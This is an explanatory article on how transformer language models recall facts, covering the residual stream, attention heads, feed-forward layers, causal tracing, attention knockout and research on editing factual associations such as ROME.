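# Factual recall in transformers: how feed-forward layers and attention retrieve facts, and how model edits travel between them

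## Residual stream, attention heads and feed-forward layers

Factual recall in a language model is the process inside the network that turns the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of" into a high probability for "Seattle" as the next word. The network is almost always a transformer, a stack of similar layers that turns the text so far into a probability for every possible next word. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network predicts text well, and the link between the Space Needle and Seattle ends up somewhere in those weights as a by-product. Researchers can experiment on open models to find out where the link is stored and how it reaches the output, because they can inspect and alter every number in these models.

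Facts go out of date and retraining is expensive, so research on model editing tries to change one fact by changing a small part of the weights. A successful edit would make the model place the Space Needle in Paris but keep everything else in Seattle where it was. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the place where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact, then rewrote the weights there with an editing method called ROME. Such an edit acts in one layer, at one word of the prompt, but the new answer has to come out many layers later, at a different word. The edit's success therefore depends on the components in between.

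### One fact, nine tokens

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). Papers on editing call the attribute the object. A prompt states the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the attribute.

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With one token per word, the prompt looks like this:

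| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The | Space | Needle | is | located | in | the | city | of |

Two positions matter more than the others. "Needle" is the last subject token, the first point at which the model has the whole name. "Of" is the final position, from which the model predicts the next word. A real tokenizer may split "Needle" into "Need" and "le", in which case "le" is the last subject token. Answers may also be split, and Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, count the first piece of a name, such as "Wash" for Washington, as the attribute.

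### The residual stream

At every position the model carries a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL. Each layer adds to it. With $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, the update is

$$x_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The first term on the right is the vector from the previous layer. The second, $a_i^{(l)}$, is the output of the layer's attention heads, computed from the vectors at position $i$ and all earlier positions. The third, $m_i^{(l)}$, is the output of the feed-forward layer (also "MLP", for multi-layer perceptron), which takes input only from position $i$. The starting vector $x_i^{(0)}$ encodes the token itself and, in GPT-2, its place in the sentence. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, repeats the update 48 times, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, 28 times.

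In GPT-2, the feed-forward layer takes the sum of the old vector and the attention output as input. GPT-J runs attention and the feed-forward layer in parallel, so its feed-forward layer takes only the old vector. The update has the same form in both models.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running vector the residual stream and described it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; layers communicate by adding to it and reading from it. What one component adds stays there for every later layer to read, unless a later component cancels it by writing the opposite. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain heads and neurons do this. The additive design helps an edit because a vector that an edited layer writes at "Needle" will still be there twenty layers later. The drawback is that every component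 in those twenty layers can read it, including ones that have nothing to do with cities.

Addition also makes it possible to work out how much each component contributes to a prediction. The model computes its scores for the next word, the logits, by multiplying the last vector at the final position by an output matrix $W_U$. Since that vector is a sum, the score for "Seattle" is also a sum, with one contribution from each head, one from each feed-forward layer and one from the original token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out this decomposition in full. It is slightly idealised, because transformers rescale the vector before each component uses it (layer normalization), and the scores split into separate contributions only if one treats the scaling factor as a constant.

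### Attention heads: where to read and what to copy

Feed-forward layers process each position separately, so only attention moves information from one position to another. The final token of the prompt is "of", which by itself contains no information about Seattle. Anything that the subject contributes to the answer must therefore pass through an attention head, either directly from "Needle" to "of" or in several steps through the words between them. Most of the research on factual recall relies on this constraint.

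In GPT-type models, each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions, so the vector at "Needle" is the same whether the sentence continues "is located in the city of" or "was designed by". Anything the model computes at the subject therefore cannot depend on which relation follows.

A layer contains many heads, which work in parallel and add up their outputs. One head's output at position $i$ is

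$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the share of position $i$'s attention that goes to position $j$; the shares sum to one. The value matrix $W_V$ picks out part of the vector at $j$, and the output matrix $W_O$ turns that part into something the head can add to the stream at $i$. The weights come from a second pair of matrices:

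$$\alpha_{i} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\,(x_j W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

In this formula, $d_h$ is the size of the head's internal vectors, and softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. A high score means the query from position $i$ matches the key from position $j$.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that an attention head performs two separable operations. The QK path ($W_Q$ and $W_K$) sets how strongly one position attends to another. The OV path ($W_V$ and $W_O$) sets what the head reads there and what it writes. Suppose a head at "of", the final position, gives "Needle" a weight of 0.7. It then adds 0.7 times $x_3 W_V W_O$ to the final position, and if that product points towards "Seattle", the score for "Seattle" rises. The head can fail by attending elsewhere, or by attending to "Needle" and copying the wrong information.

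Although the matrices are separate, the vector $x_3$ enters both formulas, so an edit that changes $x_3$ to make a head copy "Paris" may also change how much attention "Needle" attracts. Elhage and colleagues developed this account using toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward layers, which they called a major weakness. The algebra also applies to larger models, but whether the heads in those models have distinct roles that can be interpreted has to be checked.

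### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

A feed-forward layer consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The first matrix expands the input vector, usually to four times its length, the function suppresses most of the negative entries, and the second matrix returns the result to the original size. These layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, which is one reason to suspect that they store the facts.

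Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a reading of the two matrices that has shaped the field since. They wrote the layer as

$$FF(x) = f(x K^{\top})\, V = \sum_u f(x \cdot k_u)\, v_u$$

Each row $k_u$ of the first matrix is a key, which the layer compares with the input. Each row $v_u$ of the second is a value, a vector that the layer adds to the stream in proportion to how well its key matched. To see whether the keys respond to recognisable patterns, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 keys per layer. They collected the 25 text fragments that activated each key most and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, such as fragments that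 end in the word "substitutes"; from layer 10 on, more of them concerned a topic, such as television shows.

The evidence on values was weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of words and checked whether its top word matched the word that actually followed in the key's best example. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. In the upper layers the rate rose to only 3.5%, though this was far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. Each layer also combines many entries, so "memory" here should not suggest that a single entry holds a whole fact. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the keys in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every one of its values.

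Newer models add a gate to the first half of the layer, an extra matrix whose output multiplies the activations, but the layer's output is still a weighted sum of values. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tests the key-value reading on Gemma-2, Llama-3.1, GPT-2 and Pythia-70M. It compares the reading with its main rival, sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to break a model's activations into simpler features. In one test, a classifier predicted properties of a text from the features. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, its accuracy was 0.827 with the model's own feed-forward activations and 0.846 with the autoencoder. These scores are close, but a randomly initialised transformer reached 0.798, so the test does not sharply separate learned structure from noise.

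Papers on model editing use "key" and "value" in a coarser sense. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix alone as the memory. Their key is the layer's entire hidden activation, which includes all the matches at once, and their value is the whole vector that the second matrix returns for it. "Needle" then produces one key, and an edit changes the fact by making the matrix return a different value for that key. Neither sense refers to the keys and values inside an attention head.

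### Reading an intermediate vector: the logit lens

The output matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector into word scores. Nothing stops a researcher from applying it earlier:

$$\text{LogitLens}(x) = \text{LayerNorm}(x)\, W_U$$

This method is called the logit lens. Applying it to the vector at "Needle" halfway up the network gives a ranked list of words. If "Seattle" ranks near the top, that is some evidence that the vector already encodes the city. The lens skips all remaining layers, which amounts to treating their contributions as zero.

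The logit lens works tolerably on GPT-2 and badly on several other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top word was often just the input token. The lens's output is biased even where it looks sensible. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average word distribution under the lens differed from the model's actual one by 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the average distributions of Pythia's 160-million and 12-billion-parameter versions differ by 0.0068 bits.

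The likely cause is that the model's internal encoding changes from layer to layer, while $W_U$ fits only the last layer's encoding. Belrose and colleagues trained a small correction for each layer, the tuned lens, which removes much of the error. In studies of factual recall, a city name that appears under the logit lens in a middle layer is therefore informative, but its absence in an early layer doesn't show that the information is missing, because it may be there in a form that $W_U$ does not fit.

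### Observing and intervening

The lens can show that a vector at "Needle" encodes Seattle, but even a good lens can't show whether the later layers use that vector to produce the answer. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether the output changes.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts. Patching replaces a component's activation with the same component's activation from a different run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with two landmarks, and it applies directly to the Space Needle prompt. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt about the Louvre and saves the activations. For each component of interest, the experimenter then runs the model on the Space Needle prompt, overwrites that component's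 activation with the saved Louvre version, and compares the scores for "Paris" and "Seattle". The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Swapping landmarks locates the components that handle the landmark, while swapping "city of" for "country of" locates those that handle the relation. The experiment can't detect components that treat both prompts alike.

Putting a clean activation into a damaged run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer, while putting a damaged activation into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree. If either of two heads can deliver "Seattle", breaking one of them changes little, so both look unnecessary. If the answer needs two components together, restoring only one doesn't bring it back, so neither looks sufficient. Restoring activations late in the network can also mislead. A clean vector from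 layer 15 contains everything that layers 1 to 14 put into it, so a successful restoration shows that the information has reached layer 15, but not that layer 15 supplied it.

When researchers disable a head, other heads may also make up for part of the lost effect, about 70% of it by an estimate that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. Ablation therefore tends to understate what a component normally does. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) adds that setting an activation to zero typically puts the network in a state unlike any it met in training. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which studied models of up to 6 billion parameters, found that different ways of corrupting the input and scoring the output could lead to different conclusions. Work on facts relies mainly on causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject and then restores single activations, and attention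 knockout, which blocks one position from attending to another.

Many of these experiments take their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues built to test edits. Each record pairs a true fact with a false replacement to which the model initially assigns a lower probability. It also includes rephrased prompts and, to check that the edit leaves other facts unchanged, prompts about similar subjects.

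### The two-stage hypothesis

Together, these parts suggest that recall happens in two stages. In the first, enrichment, feed-forward layers at "Needle" respond to the name by adding associated attributes, such as Seattle, tower and tourism, to the residual stream. By the second, extraction, the final position contains information about the relation, which attention heads in later layers use to read the vector at "Needle" and promote the attribute that fits. Meng and colleagues proposed a version in which middle feed-forward layers hold the facts and attention only copies the result. Geva and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, gave more weight to the earlier feed-forward layers and argued that the heads often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own weights. The difference matters for editing because a head that stores the Space Needle's location may still promote "Seattle"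 after a feed-forward layer is rewritten. Both versions make testable predictions. Attributes should build up at "Needle" before the relation appears in the prompt, and silencing the feed-forward layers there should prevent this. Blocking attention from "of" to "Needle" in the later layers should stop the model from recalling the answer. A new value in a single feed-forward layer should change the final output to "Paris" if it enters at the first stage.

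## How feed-forward layers add attributes to the subject

Researchers have tested the first stage, enrichment, by corrupting the subject and checking what restores the answer, and by switching layers off and checking what disappears. In these tests, feed-forward layers play a large role in every model family examined so far, but it is much less clear which layers hold a given fact.

### Causal tracing

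Causal tracing measures how much of a lost answer a single clean vector can bring back. Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL three times on each prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The experimenter saves the vectors at every position and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, with three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. The model loses some of the information about which landmark the prompt names, so it will probably get the city wrong.
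3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but at one position and one layer the experimenter overwrites the damaged vector with the clean one. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

Write $P(o)$ for the probability of the correct answer in the clean run and $P_*(o)$ for its probability in the corrupted run. Two differences then summarise the experiment:

$$\text{TE} = P(o) - P_*(o) \qquad\quad \text{IE} = P_{*,\ \text{clean } x_i^{(l)}}(o) - P_*(o)$$

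The total effect (TE) is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer, and the indirect effect (IE) is how much restoring one clean vector raises it again. If noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 60% to 10% and restoring one vector raised it to 35%, the total effect would be 50 percentage points and the indirect effect 25.

Across 1,000 factual statements, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. The vector at the last subject token in layer 15 of 48 had an average indirect effect of 8.7 points, so restoring that one vector recovered a little under half of the lost probability. Vectors at the final position in the last layers also had strong effects, as expected, because the prediction is computed from that position. The new finding was that vectors at the subject had strong effects even though they are far below the output and several words before the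 answer.

Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of feed-forward layers and of attention separately. At the last subject token, restoring feed-forward outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the final position. This is what we would expect if feed-forward layers supply the city at "Needle" and attention later carries it to "of".

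### Severing the feed-forward layers

A clean vector at layer 15 could have its effect because it already encodes the city, or because the layers above derive the city from the name. Meng and colleagues designed a further test to distinguish these possibilities.

They again put a clean vector into the damaged run at "Needle", but froze the feed-forward outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run, so those layers could not respond to the clean vector. If the vector already encoded Seattle, freezing the layers should have little effect on the answer, because later attention heads could still read the city. If it encoded only the name, the model should fail to recover the answer, because the layers that would have turned the name into a city were frozen.

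With feed-forward outputs frozen, clean vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. The change happened across the middle layers. Freezing attention outputs instead produced no such transition. This result is stronger evidence than the 6.6 points because it shows that the low-layer vectors work only if later feed-forward layers can act on them. But the test covers only the layers above the restored vector. It can't rule out a contribution from the layers below, because the clean vector already includes whatever they contributed.

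From these results, Meng and colleagues inferred that the middle feed-forward layers store facts, which is the assumption behind ROME. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. The tracing data don't fully support this conjecture, which also relies on an earlier finding that swapping the order of transformer layers changes a model's behaviour very little.

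### Counting the attributes at the subject

Causal tracing scores only one answer per prompt. But the vector at "Needle" can't depend on the relation that follows, so to be useful it would have to encode the city, the architect and the height at once. Geva and colleagues (2023) tried to count the attributes encoded in such vectors in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

Their measure, the attributes rate, is the share of the 50 top-ranked tokens at a given position and layer that appear among a subject's candidate attributes. To collect the candidates, they retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs for each subject with a standard keyword search and kept the less common whole words. To get the top-ranked tokens, they applied the logit lens to the vector at that position and layer. For "Iron Man", the vector at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL gave words such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "armor".

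At the last subject token, the rate climbed through the layers to nearly 50% in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, it stayed well below that at the first subject token, the word after the subject and the final position. The starting embeddings explain only part of the rate at the last subject token. The embedding of each subject's best single token had an average rate of 19.3% in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J, while the average of all the subject's token embeddings had a rate of only 4.1% and 11.5%.

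The attributes rate treats any uncommon word that occurs in paragraphs about the subject as a candidate attribute, without checking that the word states a fact. The top words for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The logit lens is another weakness, particularly in early layers, where it may miss information that is present. Geva and colleagues acknowledged this, but thought it unlikely to explain the whole rise in the rate, partly because the rate still increased in the last few layers, where the lens is more accurate.

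To find the source of the added words, they zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive layers at the last subject token and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Zeroing early feed-forward outputs cut the rate by about 88% on average, while zeroing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. They found similar trends in GPT-J. The model also depends on the enriched vector. When they gave later attention layers a subject vector from an early layer, the share of prompts in which attention promoted the answer fell by up to half.

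### Early layers or middle layers?

Meng and colleagues emphasize middle layers, while Geva and colleagues emphasize early ones. Some of the disagreement is only about wording, since layer 15 of 48 is less than a third of the way up and could be called either early or middle. The rest arises because the two experiments measure different things.

Restoration works best at intermediate layers. In a very low layer, attention has moved little information from "Space" to "Needle", so the clean vector lacks part of the name. In a very high layer, the heads at later positions have already read the damaged vector, so restoring the clean one comes too late. The peak at layer 15 may therefore mark the best point to restore the subject, which need not be the layer that contributes most to recalling the fact.

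Zeroing has the opposite bias. Zeroing ten layers near the bottom gives every layer above them an input unlike any from training, so the higher layers may fail to add attributes that they would normally add. The 88% drop therefore shows that the higher layers depend on the early ones, but not that all the missing attributes came from the early layers' weights. Both experiments support the view that feed-forward layers across a broad range of depths do something essential at the subject, but neither shows which matrix holds the link between the Space Needle and Seattle.

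### How many layers a single fact needs

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) traced individual facts through the layers of Meta's 32-layer LLaMA 3.1 8B and Alibaba's 36-layer Qwen3 8B. They used 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model, all with one-token answers that the model got right. For each prompt, they looked for an attribute-computation path, a set of layers that is enough to process the subject but would not be if any layer were removed.

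The search begins with an operation called lock, which copies the subject's vectors after some layer, such as layer 5, into every higher layer. The subject then stays as it was at layer 5 while the rest of the prompt runs normally. If the model still answers "Seattle", the subject needed no processing above layer 5. The lowest layer that passes this test averaged 4.61 in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen, but was 15 or even 20 for some facts.

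These averages are much earlier, relative to the depth of the network, than the causal tracing peak in GPT-2 XL. The models and criteria differ, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Lock also lets computation continue at the later words and the final position. A pass means that work at the subject is finished, but the attention heads that read the subject may still have to derive the city from the information there.

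The other operation, isolate, tests which of the lower layers matter. It requires a second prompt with the same relation, a subject of the same kind and token length, and a different answer. Hochman and colleagues paired "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with the same prompt about Bill Gates. The experimenter proposes a path, for instance layers 4 and 8. Layer 4 receives Merkel's starting embedding, and layer 8 receives the output of layer 4. The skipped layers in between receive Gates's vectors, so any information passed from them to other words is wrong. If the model still answers "German", the answer did not depend on the skipped layers. A greedy search builds the path from the bottom up, at each step skipping as many layers as possible without losing the correct answer.

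Counting the starting embedding, the paths averaged 5.91 steps in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen. Very few facts needed only one layer, which counts against the idea that a single feed-forward layer looks up the city and the others contribute nothing. The term "non-contiguous" in the paper's title fits Qwen better than LLaMA, since 78.6% of Qwen's paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 33.1% of LLaMA's. Each layer in a path combines attention and feed-forward, so the paths don't show which of the two was responsible.

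Hochman and colleagues then dropped the requirement that the path end at the lowest sufficient layer. In 80.1% of cases in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen, the search found a different path that also gave the right answer. These paths were longer and ended much deeper, after large jumps. They averaged 9.47 steps and ended at layer 13.93 on average in LLaMA, compared with 10.47 steps and layer 18.06 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts in each model, the early part of one path worked when joined to the late part of the other. So a model may be able to compute the same fact about a subject through several sets of layers.

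The subject vector at the end of the path is often not enough by itself to produce the answer. Hochman and colleagues placed this final vector in all the layers above the endpoint and fed counterfactual vectors to all the layers below. The model then missed the answer for 44.5% of primary paths, which are the ones that end early, in LLaMA and 56.05% in Qwen. The final vector was still necessary, because overwriting it and everything above it made the model miss the answer in more than 99% of primary paths.

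This is compatible with the lock results, where a single frozen vector was enough, because lock leaves the lower layers clean. Words after the subject can attend to it in those layers and pick up information that the final vector no longer supplies in the form they need. In a separate test, at least one layer of the path had to pass clean information from the subject to later words in 50.1% of LLaMA's primary paths and 63.8% of Qwen's. About 15% of all paths needed this as early as layer 0, where the attribute was not expected to exist yet. The information passed this early may be part of the subject's name. Either way, enrichment doesn't always finish before other positions start to take information from the subject.

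Hochman and colleagues' interventions show that the deeper layers can compute the attribute when the usual route is unavailable. The researchers leave open whether an unperturbed model uses these alternative paths or whether the paths are left over from training. The location of the alternative paths also depends on the method. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with the most recent clean vector instead of a counterfactual one, the primary paths hardly changed, but the alternative paths ended around layer 18 in LLaMA and layer 21 in Qwen. Their greedy search also misses paths, so there could be more than they found.

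Because of this redundancy, if an edit gives layer 17 a new value that points to Paris, other layers may still be able to produce Seattle. The redundancy may also help explain why edits work in layers that tracing doesn't single out.

### From name tokens to a known entity

Before any layer can look up facts about the Space Needle, the model has to recognise the full name, because neither "Space" nor "Needle" alone identifies the landmark or its city. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, studied this step in detail. It used a deliberately narrow task in which the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays. Athletes' names suit this purpose because many people share a name like "Michael" or "Jordan", so the model has to combine the names to identify the athlete.

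For athletes with two-token names, the first stage can be reduced to a few parts. Attention in layers 0 and 1 copies the first name's embedding to the surname position, where feed-forward layers 2 to 6 process the sum of the two embeddings. After layer 6, a simple linear classifier can read the sport from the output. Ablating the other layers at that position did little damage. The remaining stack of five feed-forward layers, taken from a pretrained model, gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes. This is probably the clearest demonstration that early feed-forward layers can perform a lookup, though it covers only one relation in one model.

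Nanda and colleagues then tried to find out how the five layers add the attribute, and by their own account mostly failed. Single neurons, meaning single entries of a layer's hidden activation, were a reasonable place to start. Ferrando and colleagues explain that the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, which makes individual entries more likely to have their own meaning. In the simplest scheme, a neuron would fire for "Michael" together with "Jordan" and write "basketball" into the residual stream. Nanda and colleagues found that the neurons that wrote the sport did respond to the combination of names. But much of that response was already present in their input, so earlier neurons must have computed part of it.

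A classifier's accuracy at identifying the sport improved gradually from layer to layer. This rules out the idea that the first of these layers only scramble each name into an arbitrary code, unrelated to sport, for later ones to look up. A classifier should do no better than chance on such codes. The layers also depended on one another's outputs, so they weren't just five copies of the same lookup.

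Nanda and colleagues could not assign the lookup to particular neurons or to a single layer, which agrees with the long paths that Hochman and colleagues later found in other models. They suspect that the lookup may have few tidy intermediate steps to find, because no rule connects George Brett's name with baseball and so nothing in training favors such steps. They recommend treating the early layers as a large table of embeddings for multi-token names and studying how later layers use the entries. They may also have had too little data, since they used 1,500 facts to study five layers of about 10,000 neurons each.

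### Early attention in Qwen models

Most of the early work used GPT-type models. To test whether the result holds more widely, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that each model knew. The DeepSeek models are versions of Qwen and LLaMA trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so they don't add a separate architecture.

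In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, restoring feed-forward outputs had the strongest effects at the last subject token, as in the original study. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model built on it, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect. Choe and colleagues concluded that Qwen-type models store more of their factual associations in early attention than in feed-forward layers.

The paper's own severing test suggests the opposite. For each kind of module, the test takes the layer where the effects were most concentrated, replaces its output with the corrupted version, and measures how much of the indirect effect disappears.

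| Model | Drop after severing feed-forward | Drop after severing attention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 69.5% | 31.3% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.4% | 10.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 83.6% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.6% | −0.1% |

Severing early attention did less damage in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL, whereas it should have done more if early attention were Qwen's main store of facts. Choe and colleagues reply that the test understates attention's role because information can flow around a severed attention layer. They therefore switched to a knockout like that of Geva and colleagues, in which they zeroed five consecutive layers at the last subject token and counted how many of the model's top 50 output words were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Blocking early attention substantially lowered this count in the Qwen and DeepSeek models.

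But a model that can't attend from "Needle" to "Space" can't recognize the name "Space Needle". The Pythia work suggests that joining name tokens is a main task of the earliest attention layers, so knocking out those layers would damage recall even if the feed-forward weights stored every fact. The Qwen results could reflect a greater dependence on joining name tokens, perhaps because of how the tokenizer splits names. Choe and colleagues raise tokenization as a possible cause but leave the question open.

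The split between families also has exceptions. GPT-2 Large showed a strong contribution from early attention, LLaMA-3.2-3B lost more from the attention knockout, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation gave inconsistent results. Severing the feed-forward layers mattered in all four families. The evidence supports a larger role for early attention, alongside feed-forward layers, in many Qwen models, but it doesn't establish that attention stores the facts.

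### Where the weights could keep a fact

Ablation shows which parts of a model are necessary for recall, but a necessary part may not contain the fact. Two theory papers from 2026 describe possible alternatives, and their designs are nearly opposite.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, develop the view that feed-forward layers are the store. A Hebbian memory records pairs of keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$ by adding their products into one matrix, $W = \sum_j v_j k_j^{\top}$. Asking it for fact $i$ gives

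$$W k_i = v_i\,\langle k_i, k_i\rangle + \sum_{t \ne i} v_t\,\langle k_t, k_i\rangle$$

The term before the sum is the wanted value, and the sum is cross-talk from all the other facts, which is small if the keys hardly overlap. A feed-forward layer can do better than a plain matrix, because its first half turns the keys into longer vectors that overlap less. For a layer with $m$ hidden neurons, vectors of size $d$ and randomly spread keys and values, Garcia and colleagues construct weights that store $F$ facts with a margin of at least

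$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{m\,d}}$$

where $C$ is a constant and the margin is the lead of the correct value over its closest rival. The margin stays positive until $F \log F$ approaches $m d$, which is roughly the number of weights. Up to a constant, no design can store more. A scheme with one neuron per fact would stop at $m$ facts and waste a factor of nearly $d$. This offers a reason for the trouble in Pythia: a layer that used its weights efficiently would spread every fact over many neurons, and no single one would mean "Michael Jordan".

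The paper also proves that every feed-forward layer is exactly a Hebbian memory of its own inputs and outputs, after a correction for correlations among the hidden activations. If the layer computes $B\phi(x)$, storing its outputs on a set of examples gives $B\hat\Sigma$, where $\hat\Sigma$ is the average of $\phi(x)\phi(x)^{\top}$, and multiplying by $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$ recovers $B$. This identity holds for any layer, trained or untrained, as long as $\hat\Sigma$ has an inverse, so it can't be evidence that a particular layer of GPT-2 XL stores facts about landmarks. The constructed layers work inside small transformers on artificial recall tasks. Replacing one with a layer that held other facts changed the answers almost perfectly, so in those models, at least, the facts were in the feed-forward weights.

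The rival design stores the facts in the subject's vector. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) give each of $N$ subjects an embedding made of $R$ blocks, one for the answer to each relation. The Space Needle's embedding would have one block for its city and another for its architect. The feed-forward layer then only selects the block for the requested relation. They prove that vectors of size $6R\log N + 1$ are enough, with a feed-forward layer whose width also grows only with $R \log N$. The design needs about as many parameters in total as one that stores the facts in the layers, because the embedding table still has a row for every subject.

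Ravfogel and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 invented subjects with up to 16 relations and found that the models learned much the same structure. They then froze the trained feed-forward layer and wrote an entirely new set of invented facts into the subject embeddings. The model could still answer many questions about the new facts. The frozen layer could not have memorised these facts, so it must have learned a general way of selecting facts from the embeddings.

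This design is hard to apply directly to "The Space Needle". A selector needs the relation as input, which isn't available at "Needle", so it could only work at later positions. A real model's embedding table also has no row for the Space Needle, because the name has several tokens, so the model has to build the vector from them, as Ravfogel and colleagues recognise. The weights that turn "Space" and "Needle" into a vector with Seattle in it must contain the information that links the name to the city, and the knockout results make early feed-forward layers the obvious candidate. The two designs may therefore describe successive steps, in which feed-forward layers at the subject store the facts and write them into a vector, and later components select from it.

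Five pretrained models show signs of such a vector. For each relation, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear map from the vector at the last subject token to the answer's row in the output matrix, then tested it on new subjects. They scored the maps by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. For people, the score rose from 0.44 at the embeddings to 0.69 at the best layer; for buildings, the best layer reached 0.56. On a separate set of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, accuracy peaked about three quarters of the way up in all three models tested. One of these was LLaMA 3.1 8B, where lock already succeeded at a much lower average layer of 4.61. The subject's vector seems to become easier to translate into output words long after the model has the information it needs.

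These maps only read from the vector, and the causal tests in this work cover only the invented facts. But the OV path of an attention head is also a linear map, so a head at "of" could in principle extract the city from such a vector in one step.

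## How attention heads carry the attribute to the final position

The enriched vector at "Needle" can't affect the answer until attention moves information from it to "of", where the model predicts the next word. The heads might move the landmark's name, with later layers finding the city, or they might move the city itself. Geva and colleagues investigated this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J by blocking attention between the two positions and examining what it normally carries.

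### Blocking attention to the subject

Their method, attention knockout, adds a term $M_{ij}$ to each query-key score $e_{ij}$ before the softmax:

$$\alpha_{i} = \text{softmax}_j(e_{ij} + M_{ij})$$

Normally $M_{ij}$ is zero for every position $j$ up to $i$. To stop "of" from attending to "Needle", the experimenter sets $M_{9,3}$ to minus infinity in every head of a layer. The softmax then gives "Needle" a weight of zero and divides the attention among the remaining positions. The vector at "Needle" stays intact, and other words can still attend to it. Knockout therefore tests whether information travels between two positions at a given depth, unlike causal tracing, which tests where the information is present.

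The same information could cross in a neighbouring layer, so Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the final position across several consecutive layers at a time, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it answered correctly. In both models, blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, so a probability of 0.5 could fall to 0.2. Blocking attention to the other earlier positions lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect appeared in earlier layers. In "The Space Needle is located in the city of", information about the relation ("located in the city") therefore seems to reach "of" before information about the Space Needle does. This order held whether the prompt named the subject or the relation first.

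Part of the 60% drop is unrelated to the subject. In GPT-type models, the answer's probability typically drops whenever the final position can't attend to the first token, whatever that token is, and in some of the prompts the first token belongs to the subject. When Geva and colleagues left the first token visible, blocking the subject lowered the probability by up to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the early effect of the relation shrank even more, from about 20% to under 5%. Both peaks were still clear and at different depths, so this correction changes the sizes of the effects more than their order.

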